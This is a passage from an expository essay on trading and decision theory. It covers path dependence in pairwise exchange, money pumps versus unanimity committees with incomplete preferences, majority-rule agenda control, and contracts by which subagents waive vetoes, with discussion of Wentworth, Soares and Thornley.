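Trades between pairs are much easier to organise, but a series of them can stop too early. Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, give an example with three traders and three goods. The table shows what each trader holds and how much they value one unit of each good.

| Trader | Holds | Value of good 1 | Value of good 2 | Value of good 3 |
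|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | one each of goods 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | one each of goods 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | one each of goods 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every trader starts with a utility of 3. The first trader wants more of good 1 and would give up good 2 for it. Only the third trader has any good 1 to trade, and good 2 is worthless to them. The other two traders face the same problem, so no pair can make a beneficial trade. But all three gain if the first trader gives good 2 to the second, the second gives good 3 to the third, and the third gives good 1 to the first. Each then has two units of their favourite good and a utility of 4.

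The allocation is *pairwise optimal*, meaning that no two people can improve on it by trading with each other, but a three-way trade dominates it. David and John ended up with mushroom through a similar failure, when the waiter offered specific swaps in the wrong order. But here, reordering the two-person trades wouldn't help, because none of them is acceptable at the start.

Goldman and Starr restate two conditions that rule this out. The first, from Feldman's (1973) *Bilateral Trading, Processes, Pairwise Optimality, and Pareto Optimality*, is that everyone holds some of one good that they all value. Every pairwise optimal allocation is then undominated for the whole group. This good works like money. Suppose the three traders also hold coins, each worth one unit of utility. The first trader can buy good 1 from the third for 1.5 coins, the second can buy good 2 from the first for the same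 price, and the third can buy good 3 from the second for the same price. Both sides gain half a unit from each sale, and everyone ends with as many coins as before.

The other condition, due to Trout Rader, is that one trader holds some of every good. That trader can act as an intermediary for everyone else.

Goldman and Starr extend both results to larger groups. If no group of t or fewer people can improve on an allocation, then no larger group can either, as long as there is a good that at most t − 2 people lack or a person who lacks at most t − 2 goods. Trades among at most three people are therefore enough if all but one person holds the money-like good.

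These conditions ensure that traders end at an undominated allocation, but not that they always end at the same one. In *Decentralized Exchange, Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics and Convergence to Efficiency*, Ghosal and Porter (2010) study myopic traders who meet in random pairs, propose random exchanges and accept only those that raise their own utility. Ghosal and Porter prove that the allocations converge to pairwise optimal ones, provided that the chance of proposing a beneficial exchange doesn't shrink too quickly over time. They also note that the limit depends on the path.

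### Why preferences and starting wealth don't determine the outcome

The economist Foley argues that this path dependence undermines a standard interpretation of competitive markets. In the usual theory, everyone trades at the final equilibrium prices, so trade doesn't change the value of anyone's holdings at those prices, and people with the same tastes and starting goods end up equally well off. In real markets, Foley says, people can discover those prices only by trading at other prices first. Any sequence of mutually beneficial trades still leads to an equilibrium where no gains from trade remain, but there is generally a continuum of such equilibria, and the sequence determines which one people reach.

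By the end of Alice and Bob's first exchange, for example, both value a kilogram of rice at one kilogram of beans. At that rate, Alice started with goods worth 10 kilograms of beans and finished with goods worth 9, while Bob went from 10 to 11. Alice lost wealth by this measure even though she gained utility, because she sold her rice for less than the final price.

Two people who start out identical can also finish with different amounts if one sells her rice early at a low price and the other sells later at a higher one, even though both trade voluntarily. Foley concludes that tastes and starting goods don't determine final prices, the allocation of goods or the distribution of wealth. This is a stronger conclusion than Edgeworth's about two isolated traders, because it also applies to large markets whenever people exchange goods before prices settle.

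### Hidden state

Path dependence becomes harder to recognise when an observer sees only part of the state. Suppose Alice and Bob trade with outsiders as a single market, and outsiders see only their combined rice and beans. Alice cares more about rice, and her utility is her beans multiplied by the square of her rice. Bob cares more about beans, and his utility is his rice multiplied by the square of his beans. Alice starts with 2 kilograms of rice and 8 of beans, and Bob with 8 of rice and 2 of beans, so both have a utility of 32.

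Again, accepting either of two offers rules out the other. In the first, Alice gives Bob 3 kilograms of beans for 6 of rice. She ends with 8 kilograms of rice and 5 of beans, and Bob ends with 2 of rice and 5 of beans. In the second, she gives him 6 kilograms of beans for 3 of rice. She ends with 5 kilograms of rice and 2 of beans, and Bob ends with 5 of rice and 8 of beans. The first exchange raises Alice's utility to 320 and Bob's to 50, while the second raises Alice's to 50 and Bob's to 320. Both exchanges end on the contract curve and leave the pair with the same total of 10 kilograms of each good.

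An outsider then offers the pair one kilogram of rice for one of beans. If they made the first exchange, Alice accepts, because her utility rises to 324 and Bob's doesn't change. If they made the second, they refuse. Alice's utility would fall from 50 to 36 if she took the trade alone, and Bob's would fall from 320 to 294 if he did. Sharing the trade wouldn't help, because both now value a kilogram of rice at only 0.8 kilograms of beans. If the outsider instead offers a kilogram of beans for one of rice, the pair refuses if they made the first exchange and accepts if they made the second. Their combined holdings are the same in both cases, so an outsider who knows only the totals can't tell which offer they will accept.

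The explanation is *hidden state*, a part of the agent's state that affects its choices but that the observer has left out. Here the hidden state is the division of goods between Alice and Bob, which depends on the offer they received first. The division affects which outside trades they accept only because their tastes differ. When both had the utility from the earlier example, they valued rice and beans one for one everywhere on the contract curve, so the division made no difference.

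An observer can remove this kind of inconsistency by splitting one visible state into several according to its history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. No single ranking of the two cities fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if each city counts as a different state depending on where the traveller came from, because each route then has its own ranking. No offer can change where the traveller came from, so the traveller can never trade one version of New York for the other.

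For Alice and Bob, splitting the state means treating each way of dividing 10 kilograms of rice and 10 of beans between them as a separate state. This merely corrects a mistake in how the observer described the market. A state is defined as everything any subagent cares about, and Alice and Bob care about what each of them has, so the outcomes to rank were always assignments of goods to people, not totals. Once the states are complete, the pair's choices follow the unanimity rule and no longer appear to reverse.

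The order of offers still matters when the states are described correctly. No single utility function can account for the preference gap between the two final allocations, and without side payments the pair will stay at whichever one they reached first.

### Path dependence in laboratory markets

Laboratory experiments can show how far real traders spread out along the contract curve. *Market Dynamics in Edgeworth Exchange* (Gjerstad, 2004) reports five sessions, each with six buyers and six sellers. Every buyer started with 1,800 units of currency and every seller with 18 units of a commodity, and their payments depended on how much of each they held when trading closed. Anyone could post a price at any time, and a trade took place whenever a buyer's bid met a seller's asking price. Each session had 12 or 15 three-minute trading periods, and holdings returned to their starting levels before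 each new period.

These conditions allowed for a lot of path dependence. The payment formula gave people nothing unless they held some of both goods, so everyone's starting holdings were worth nothing. Any division of the gains would have been better than no trade, so voluntary trades could have led almost anywhere on the contract curve.

Average holdings moved close to the competitive equilibrium, where each buyer would buy 7 units at a price of about 91. By the final period of four of the five sessions, the average allocation was within 3% of equilibrium and the average price within 3.1%. Most trades took place away from the equilibrium price, so the traders didn't get there by waiting for the right price, as in tâtonnement. In the remaining session, prices moved away from equilibrium after the seventh period. Sellers in that session and one other often sold units at a loss, and Gjerstad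 finds more evidence of convergence in those two sessions after accounting for these mistakes.

The early periods give a better idea of what happens when people trade only once. Gjerstad measured distance from equilibrium on a scale where 1 corresponds to each person trading one unit too many or too few at the equilibrium price. His fitted curves start at distances between about 0.2 and 2.4 and end between about 0.2 and 0.7. Each buyer would buy 7 units in equilibrium, so the first outcomes were sometimes far from it, but they moved closer as the traders gained experience.

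Most of the convergence happened during trading within a period, so repetition doesn't explain all of it. The last five prices in a period were on average about 71% as far from equilibrium as the first five, excluding the late periods of the session that diverged. From one period to the next, the gap between the average price and equilibrium shrank only to about 90% of its previous size.

The results are less informative about individuals. All the buyers in a session had the same starting goods and payment formula, but they typically traded at different prices even within one period. Average holdings can match the competitive prediction while some buyers do better than others, as one would expect from Foley's argument. Resetting everyone's holdings also prevented an early bad trade from having lasting effects, whereas in an ordinary market the loss would carry over.

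The number of available trading partners also affects the outcome. In Ghosal and Porter's simulations, final wealth was closely related to starting wealth when most traders could deal with one another. When everyone had to trade through a single person at the centre of a network, the relation was random.

The evidence therefore suggests that path dependence has little effect on average outcomes when a dozen people can choose among several partners and repeat the same market many times. It gives much less reason to expect a small effect in a committee. A buyer who dislikes one seller's price can go to another, but David can't replace John with someone who likes anchovy. Edgeworth's definition of perfect competition rules out agreements under which nobody may recontract without everyone's consent, and the unanimity rule is such an agreement. Extra traders narrow the contract curve because they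 can make deals that leave someone out, whereas a new committee member adds another veto, which can create preference gaps but never close one.

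## How order dependence differs from cyclic preference

David and John's choices can look inconsistent. They keep mushroom when the waiter offers anchovy and keep anchovy when he offers pepperoni, but give up mushroom for pepperoni. An agent with *cyclic preferences*, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, would make the same choices. But a trader can take money from that agent again and again, which he can't do to a committee whose members all hold vetoes.

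### How a money pump works

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship with a salary of $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each has a better title for only a little less money. But the professor prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. A corrupt dean gives the professor contract A and then charges $20 for each of three exchanges.

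| Exchange | Why the professor accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | much higher salary | $20 |
| C for B | better title | $40 |
| B for A | better title | $60 |

The professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. The professor's preferences haven't changed, so the dean can start again. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting state with less money. The exact fee doesn't matter, because anyone who strictly prefers one option to another should be willing to pay something for it, even if only a cent.

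A professor who knew the dean's plan could escape this version. They would stop at contract C, because taking B would lead them to buy back A, and they prefer C to A.

However, the dean can also exploit a professor who thinks ahead. Suppose he first asks for $20 to end the discussion and leave contract A in place. If the professor refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B, and if they refuse that too, he will offer to exchange A for C. The professor would accept the last offer, so the offer of B is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The demand for $20 is therefore a choice between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B. The professor pays, although they could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

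### Why unanimous trading stops

Each trade that a unanimity agent accepts raises at least one subagent's utility and lowers nobody's. The agent can never return to a state it has left, because some trade on the way back would have to lower that subagent's utility, and the subagent would veto it. With n states, the agent therefore makes at most n − 1 trades. David and John make at most three, because their longest run of improvements is cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, sausage.

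Fees don't change this, as long as the state includes the agent's money. A money pump would leave the agent with the same pizza and less money, which is worse for whoever paid, so a series of trades that never lowers anyone's utility can't end that way. If there are infinitely many states, trading may go on forever, for instance because an outsider keeps giving the pair another dollar, but the pair still never return to an earlier state.

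The sum of the subagents' utilities rises with every accepted trade, as in Uzawa's barter process. No score can rise with every trade the professor accepts, because it would have to rise from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, making A's score higher than itself.

The proof assumes that tastes stay the same. If David and John both wanted anchovy at lunch and pepperoni at dinner, a trader could charge them for two switches a day. The proof also requires a complete description of the state. In the market where Alice has 2 kilograms of rice and 8 of beans and Bob has 8 of rice and 2 of beans, suppose a broker buys 6 kilograms of rice from Bob for 2.9 of beans, then sells the rice to Alice for 3 of beans. Alice's utility rises from 32 to 320 and Bob's from 32 to about 48. An outsider who sees only the totals would see the market go from 10 kilograms of each good to 10 of rice and 9.9 of beans,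 as if someone had pumped it. But the broker can't keep profiting this way for long, because Alice and Bob now value rice at almost the same rate and have almost nothing left to gain from trade.

The unanimity agent also relies on refusing to trade across preference gaps. If David and John swapped freely across gaps, they might exchange pepperoni for anchovy and then pay a dollar to swap back, because a dollar is too little to close the gap. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this kind of scheme "non-forcing". An agent that picks arbitrarily across a gap might stop at anchovy, leaving the trader with no profit, whereas the professor's preferences require accepting each exchange.

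### The price of a round trip

The two kinds of agent also differ in how much an outsider must pay to take them around a loop. Suppose two friends, Maya and Leo, share a pepperoni pizza, and each can veto a change. Pepperoni is worth $2 more than mushroom to Maya, mushroom is worth $3 more than pepperoni to Leo, and neither can pay the other. An outsider who wants them to switch to mushroom must pay Maya at least $2, while Leo will agree for nothing. To switch them back, the outsider must pay Leo at least $3. The friends end up with the pizza they started with and at least $5 of the outsider's money.

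The professor paid $60 to go around a loop, whereas Maya and Leo receive $5. A single person with a complete ranking would break even. If she valued mushroom at $1 more than pepperoni, she would pay up to $1 to switch to mushroom and want at least $1 to switch back.

The same calculation works for any number of subagents and states. If vᵢ(x) is the dollar value of state x to subagent i, the least an outsider can pay to move the agent from x to y is

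Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y)).

The outsider has to cover every loss and receives nothing for the gains. Around a loop, each subagent's gains and losses cancel, so anyone who gains at one step must lose at another. The outsider's total payment is therefore positive unless every subagent values all the states in the loop equally. An outsider who could charge Leo for the switch to mushroom and Maya for the switch back could recover the $5, in effect by passing money between them. The outsider still could not make a profit, because neither friend would agree to a series of trades that ended with the same pizza and less money.

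Economists have observed this difference between buying and selling prices in experiments, and often explain it by saying that losses hurt more than equal gains please. Mandler's *Introduction* derives it from incomplete preferences instead. An agent with several valuations can judge a change by the valuation least favorable to it, since any change acceptable on that valuation is acceptable on the others. Here Maya sets the price of moving to mushroom and Leo sets the price of moving back. The total is high because a different person sets each price, and neither needs to feel losses more strongly than gains.

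### A comparison with conservative fields

Wentworth compares preferences without cycles to *conservative fields* in physics, such as the electric field around stationary charges. Moving an electron against the field's force takes energy, and moving it with the force releases energy. In a conservative field, the energy needed to get from one point to another is the same along every path, so the total around any loop is zero. Such a field has a potential, which assigns a number to each point so that the difference between two numbers gives the energy needed to move between those points. A utility function similarly assigns a number to each option so that the difference between two numbers gives the preference between those options. The comparison shows that ruling out cycles is a serious restriction, since most possible fields are not conservative.

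It fits an agent with a single utility function measured in money, like the person who broke even. The professor is like a field that releases energy on every lap, and the dean collects that energy. Maya and Leo are like neither, because the outsider has to pay $5 to move them around a loop.

Maya and Leo are better compared to a heavy box on a rough floor. Pushing the box takes effort in either direction, so nobody can extract energy by moving it in a circle, and it stays where it was last left. Each friend alone is like a conservative field, because that friend's gains and losses cancel around a loop, and the vetoes act like friction. The absence of cycles therefore stops an outsider from profiting, but it doesn't give the agent a utility function or make its final state independent of the path.

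### Committees that decide by majority

A committee can have cyclic preferences even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose Ruth joins David and John, and the three decide by majority instead of giving everyone a veto. Ruth likes mushroom best, then anchovy, then pepperoni. David and John outvote her to choose pepperoni over mushroom, John and Ruth outvote David to choose mushroom over anchovy, and David and Ruth outvote John to choose anchovy over pepperoni. This is a Condorcet cycle, and *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* uses the same pattern of rankings to show that majority rule can be intransitive.

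A waiter who controls the order of votes can use the cycle to make all three worse off. Suppose they have a fresh anchovy pizza and the waiter wants to get rid of a cold one. Their full rankings, from best to worst, are as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | fresh anchovy | cold anchovy | pepperoni | mushroom |
| John | pepperoni | mushroom | fresh anchovy | cold anchovy |
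| Ruth | mushroom | fresh anchovy | cold anchovy | pepperoni |

The waiter offers mushroom, then pepperoni, then cold anchovy. Each offer wins by two votes to one, and the three finish with the cold anchovy, which they all rank below the fresh anchovy they started with. If the waiter had offered the cold anchovy first, all three would have voted against it. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the same pattern of rankings, in which a legislature moves among four policies.

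The earlier proof fails for majority voting because each accepted trade makes somebody worse off. David loses when the group trades anchovy for mushroom, Ruth when it trades mushroom for pepperoni, and John when it trades pepperoni for cold anchovy. If all three had vetoes, David would block each of the waiter's offers and they would keep the fresh anchovy.

Ali and colleagues credit the political scientist Richard McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) with the observation that an agenda setter can exploit majority cycles to obtain any desired outcome, provided the range of possible policies is rich enough and voters are myopic. The typical case is a policy that varies along several dimensions, such as the level of a tax and how to spend the revenue. The setter makes a series of proposals, chosen so that a majority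 prefers each one to the one before.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that such a sequence generally connects almost any two policies, including policies that everyone likes less than the starting point. The proof assumes only that voters' utilities are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The theorem also covers other rules under which one side always has the power to decide, however the members divide. It does not cover unanimity, because neither side of a divided committee can then impose a change.

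A remote policy may be difficult to reach in practice. Feld, Grofman and Miller found in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move votes towards the centre of the range of policies than away from it, so they expect plausible agendas to produce fairly central outcomes. That is only a tendency, but under unanimity no sequence of offers can move a committee to an outcome that even one member ranks below the starting point.

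### Choices that only look cyclic

*Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) concerns an agent like David and John, whose choices appear to go in a circle although its preferences don't. Mandler distinguishes two meanings of "preference". In the first, preferences are the agent's judgments about what is better for it, which must be transitive for the agent to avoid harm but can be incomplete. In the second, they are whatever the agent chooses. Such preferences can be intransitive, but they are complete by definition because keeping the present state counts as choosing it.

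To turn David and John's apparent cycle into a money pump, a trader would have to get them to trade pepperoni for anchovy, anchovy for mushroom, and mushroom for pepperoni. They would accept only the last of these trades. The other two apparent preferences come from refusals, and a trader can't collect a fee on a trade they refuse. In the professor's cycle, by contrast, the professor will pay for every trade.

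Another explanation is that the pair's tastes change depending on what they hold, so they like anchovy more once they have it. Behavioural economists often explain attachment to the status quo this way. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several agents, and makes it impossible to judge whether a decision left the person better or worse off. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, adds that a theory with a new set of preferences for every decision risks being unfalsifiable, whereas a single set of incomplete preferences predicts how the agent will choose over time. For David and John, it predicts that no series of voluntary trades will take them from pepperoni to mushroom.

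### Telling the two patterns apart

Choices between pairs of options are weak evidence of cyclic preferences. Suppose someone has no preference among three options but must pick one from each pair and does so at random. Two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle, so a quarter of such people would appear to have cyclic preferences.

Experimenters can reduce this problem by letting people decline to choose. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues ran two experiments with real goods, in which some participants had to choose and others could pay a small cost to defer. When they did choose, participants who could defer were generally more consistent, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice. This suggests that some apparent irrationality comes from forcing people to choose between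 options they can't rank.

Indifference creates a similar problem, which people can avoid if they can name more than one option. In an example from *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), Anna prefers tree planting to a playground, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each may name only one project, Basel and Cora might both name the playground. It would then win, although it is worse for Anna and no better for anyone else.

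Repeated trading gives clearer evidence. If the dean keeps offering all three contracts, the professor will return to contracts they gave up earlier and accept offers they once refused. For example, they refuse B while holding A, but accept it after moving to C. An agent that follows the unanimity rule never does either unless its tastes change.

Another test is to offer a small payment for each swap around a loop, in both directions. The table assumes that every committee member receives the bonus or pays the fee, and that the amount is too small to outweigh a real preference.

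| Agent | Small fee for each swap | Small bonus for each swap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences over three states | accepts every swap in one direction and none in the other | the same |
| Indifferent among three states | refuses every swap | accepts every swap in both directions |
| David and John with mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy | accept only mushroom for pepperoni | the same |

The tester can then raise the bonus for each swap until the agent accepts, and add up the smallest payments needed, counting any fee the agent would pay as negative. The total around the loop is negative in one direction and positive in the other for an agent with cyclic preferences, and zero in both directions for an agent with a single utility function. For a unanimity agent with gaps in the loop, it is positive in both directions. For example, if each point of utility is worth a dollar to David and John,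 the tester must pay $4 to take them around their three toppings in either direction.

The loop needs at least three states to reveal a cycle. With only two, the professor would trade like an ordinary person. If they would pay up to $20 to exchange A for C, they would want at least $20 to exchange C for A.

A positive total in both directions does not prove that the agent has preference gaps. An indifferent agent may also want a few cents for each swap because trading is a nuisance. *Why Not Subagents?* allows for a small spread of this kind between buying and selling prices. To check for it, the tester can improve one of the options by more than the nuisance is worth, which will end indifference but may leave a preference gap in place.

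## Gains that vetoes pass up, and contracts that recover them

Nobody can drain money from an agent whose subagents all hold vetoes, but such an agent can still miss a gain that they all want. Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza. The waiter first offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, then to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap because it would take him from 2 points to 1, so they have no anchovy to exchange when the second offer comes, and they end up with mushroom. If they had accepted both swaps, they would have pepperoni and each be one point better off.

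The two swaps require a concession from each person. John must let anchovy replace mushroom, and David must then let pepperoni replace anchovy, which takes him from 3 to 2. If John concedes and David doesn't, they stay with anchovy, David's favorite of the three toppings and John's least favorite. Before giving up his veto, John therefore needs some assurance that David will give up his.

### Agreeing to waive vetoes

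Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that subagents can gain by signing a contract before the offers arrive. John promises not to veto the move from mushroom to anchovy, David promises not to veto the move from anchovy to pepperoni, and both keep their other vetoes. The pair then act like one person who ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so the contract closes both preference gaps. If the argument is right, an agent with gaps like these tends to end up with a complete ranking, because its subagents want the change.

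John takes a risk if the second swap might not happen. Let r be the probability that it does. If he signs the contract, he gets a utility of 3 with probability r and 1 otherwise, so his expected utility is 1 + 2r. Without it he gets 2, so he gains only if r is more than one half. David gains whatever r is, because he prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom.

The two swaps don't have to come on the same evening. Suppose that on 20% of evenings the pair hold mushroom and the waiter offers anchovy for it, and on another 40% they hold anchovy and he offers pepperoni for it. With vetoes, they refuse every time. They could instead agree to accept every swap to anchovy and toss a coin to decide each swap to pepperoni. They would then have anchovy as often as before, but on 20% of evenings they would have pepperoni instead of mushroom. Each would gain an average of 0.2 points per evening.

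Wentworth restates this randomised version in *What's hard about the shutdown problem*. It applies whenever an agent prefers one state to another and has a gap between a third state and each of them, the pattern that makes preferences strongly incomplete. The agent commits to sometimes trading the worse state for the third and sometimes trading the third for the better one, with probabilities chosen so that the third state stays as likely as before. Overall, probability moves only from the worse state to the better one, and no subagent objects to that.

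Without such a triple, this kind of contract can't help one person without hurting the other. If mushroom and anchovy were the only toppings, any contract that made anchovy more likely would hurt John, and any that made it less likely would hurt David.

### Two random offers

The same contract can help when the waiter makes open offers. Suppose the pair start with cheese and he makes two offers, each time picking mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy at random. He may pick the same topping twice, so there are nine equally likely sequences.

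With vetoes, the pair accept the first offer and then change only from mushroom to pepperoni. They finish with mushroom in two of the nine sequences, pepperoni in four and anchovy in three. The contract changes two of these results. Mushroom followed by anchovy now ends in anchovy instead of mushroom, and anchovy followed by pepperoni now ends in pepperoni instead of anchovy.

| Final topping | With vetoes | With both waivers |
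|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Pepperoni | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Anchovy | 3/9 | 3/9 |

One ninth of the probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, so each person's expected utility rises from 19/9 to 20/9. The contract also removes the order dependence. With vetoes, the pair keep whichever comes first of mushroom and anchovy, or of anchovy and pepperoni, but with the waivers they end with the same topping in either order.

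Each person would still like to be the only one who keeps his veto.

| Who waives | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19/9 | 19/9 |
| Only John | 21/9 | 18/9 |
| Only David | 18/9 | 21/9 |
| Both | 20/9 | 20/9 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by keeping his veto, whatever the other does, but both do better if both waive their vetoes than if both keep them. The contract therefore has to be binding. If David could withdraw after seeing that the first offer was anchovy, he would, and if John expected him to, John would have no reason to sign.

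### When a contract can't help both people

The vetoes pass up gains in this example only because the offers can run out. A myopic agent that receives every open offer at least once always ends in an undominated state, but two offers can't cover three toppings, so a pair holding mushroom may never get the chance to take pepperoni.

As the number of offers grows, David's expected loss from his promise increases, because pepperoni is more likely to turn up after he has got his anchovy. With four random offers, the full contract raises John's expected utility from about 2.23 to 2.62 but lowers David's from 2.23 to 2.17, so David would refuse to sign. A randomised contract solves this by always holding John to his promise but using a weighted coin, flipped before the first offer, to make David's binding only 52% of the time. The chance of anchovy then stays at one third, as it was with vetoes.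 The chance of mushroom falls from 8/81 to 1/81, the chance of pepperoni rises by the same amount, and both expected utilities rise to about 2.32.

Now suppose the waiter offers each topping exactly once, in random order. With vetoes, the pair end with pepperoni two times out of three and with anchovy otherwise, so each has an expected utility of 7/3. Under the full contract, they end with pepperoni in all six orders, but David's expected utility falls to 2 while John's rises to 3.

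No randomised contract can help both John and David in this case. If we score each topping as twice David's utility plus John's, pepperoni and anchovy both score 7 and mushroom scores 4. With vetoes, the pair always end up with pepperoni or anchovy, so they always score 7. A contract that helped both would have to raise the average score above 7, which is impossible because no topping scores more than that. The order of offers determines who gains here, but it leaves no lost gains that the two could agree to recover. Wentworth and Lorell's argument gives subagents a reason to end order dependence only when it sometimes leaves them with a dominated result.

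### Side payments

Subagents that can compensate each other have more ways to reach agreement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues this in a dialogue based on a conversation with Wentworth. In it, Wentworth describes a market in which Alice and Bob hold peppers and mushrooms. An outsider offers one trade in which Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms, and another in which Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice rejects the first and Bob rejects the second, so the market takes neither. Taking both would leave the market with two more peppers and the same number of mushrooms.

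Soares replies that capable traders would accept both offers, and Alice would give Bob one of her two extra peppers. Each would then have one more pepper than before and the same number of mushrooms. Soares thinks people who value resources will work to set up the arrangements they need to collect gains like this.

Payments can also help David and John in the case where waivers alone could not. Suppose each point of utility is worth a dollar and the waiter again offers each topping once. They keep their vetoes, except that John will pay David $1.50 to accept a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. He pays only when anchovy comes first, which happens a third of the time. They always end with pepperoni, and each has an expected utility of 2.5 including payments, up from 7/3 without them.

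The final topping no longer depends on the order of offers, but the final division of money does. David gets $1.50 if anchovy comes first and nothing otherwise. Something similar would happen to Maya and Leo, the friends with the shared pizza, if they could pay each other. Leo values mushroom $3 more than pepperoni, and Maya values pepperoni $2 more than mushroom. They would end up with mushroom wherever they started, but Leo would have to pay Maya at least $2 if they started with pepperoni and nothing if they started with mushroom. Money is part of the state, so this is still path dependence, though an observer who looks only at the pizza would miss it.

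Soares argues that sufficiently capable agents don't even need payments. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that an outsider will make one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob a dollar, and the other does the reverse. With vetoes, Bob would block the first and Alice would block the second. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each has an equal chance of winning a million dollars or losing one dollar. This contract also waives vetoes, but its gain comes from one person winning more than the other loses.

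Such agreements need more than each subagent's ranking, which is all the unanimity rule uses. In the dialogue, Wentworth asks how a group could choose among offers when its members' utilities have no common scale. Soares answers that the group also needs to know what each member considers fair. One possible standard gives each member a utility halfway between those of their best and worst deals, and it picks the same outcome even if someone doubles all their utilities.

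### Obstacles to agreement

Subagents may disagree about which offers are coming. In the opening example, John gains from the contract only if the second swap is more than 50% likely. If he puts the chance at 30%, he expects 1.6 from signing and 2 from refusing, so he refuses, however confident David is. If John instead thinks the chance is 90% when it is really 10%, he expects 2.8 from a contract that is worth only 1.2 to him. Both people then sign, though John would refuse if he knew the true odds.

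A concession can also be impossible to reverse. John has to accept anchovy first, and if the kitchen closes before the second swap, he is stuck with it. Even if the waiter offers mushroom again, David will veto it. The pair must sign the contract before they know whose concession will matter, because once they hold anchovy, David has nothing to gain from promising to give it up unless John pays him. An agent that has already made many of its choices may therefore have gaps that its subagents would once have agreed to close but no longer will.

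Even if the subagents agree on the odds and can sign in time, they still have to choose a contract. With four random offers, John and David both gain from any contract in which John's promise always holds and David's is binding between 38% and 80% of the time. David prefers the low end of that range and John the high end. If each holds out for his favourite until the offers begin, they keep their vetoes and lose the gain. Side payments have the same problem, since John and David could agree on any price between $1 and $2 for giving up anchovy. Each also has a reason to exaggerate how much he would lose by conceding. Agreement is harder still in a larger committee, because any one member can block a contract that waives everyone's vetoes.

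People overcome such obstacles to agreement every day, but these obstacles make the argument depend on what the subagents can do. Wentworth points out that the pancreas and the thalamus, which both draw on the body's supply of energy, won't start making side trades just because someone has noticed a possible gain. Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at collecting sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, but expects highly capable AI systems to do both.

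### Looking ahead without closing the gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks an agent can avoid these losses without completing its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley disputes the common claim in AI safety that mathematical theorems show an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy. The theorems cited for this claim don't establish it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, for example, includes complete preferences among the conditions for maximising expected utility, but it doesn't show that an agent without them loses anything.

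Thornley proposes a policy, now known as the *Caprice rule*, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. It might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and later be offered the egg alone in exchange for the album. An agent without this rule might accept and end up a dollar short. Under the Caprice rule it keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg with the dollar, which it has already turned down.

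David and John, as a committee with vetoes, refuse every trade across a gap, so they avoid a worse result by keeping what they have. Thornley's agent may choose either option across a gap, and it avoids a worse result by remembering what it gave up.

Thornley argues that the rule will never forbid every option open to an agent that has transitive preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can work out what it would choose at each later point. If an agent gave up pepperoni for a choice between mushroom and cheese, the rule would forbid both. But an agent with this foresight would see that both were worse than pepperoni and would keep the pepperoni, so the rule never requires it to act against its preferences. If an agent lacks the knowledge or the foresight, Thornley argues, any loss may be due to that and not to a fault in its preferences.

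Suppose an agent with David and John's combined preferences can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If it compares whole plans, it sees that keeping mushroom is worse than making both swaps, so it makes the first swap. It then either keeps anchovy or swaps it for pepperoni. Both final states are undominated, and the agent never has to rank one above the other.

John might not accept this solution, because under this policy he could finish with anchovy, which he ranks below mushroom even though the agent as a whole does not. The disagreement with Wentworth and Lorell therefore depends partly on whether the subagents are parties who must consent or only a way of describing one agent's preferences. If they are only a description, John's ranking is no objection and foresight is enough to recover the lost gain, but if they are real people with vetoes, John still needs David's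 promise.

Thornley also replies that a myopic agent doesn't foresee its later losses, so it has no reason to sign a contract that requires giving something up now. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore needs an agent with enough foresight to want the contract, but Thornley says such an agent can use that foresight to avoid dominated results while keeping the gaps in its preferences. Something outside a myopic agent could still close its gaps, such as a designer rewriting its rules or competition eliminating committees that miss too many gains.

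### Petersen's result

Wentworth doubted that Thornley's examples would carry over to realistic situations. A small decision tree with two or three trades in effect gives every other trade a probability of zero, and the problems it illustrates might matter much less in a world with many more opportunities. Sami Petersen, who has worked with Thornley, responded with a proof that covers finite decision trees of any size or complexity.

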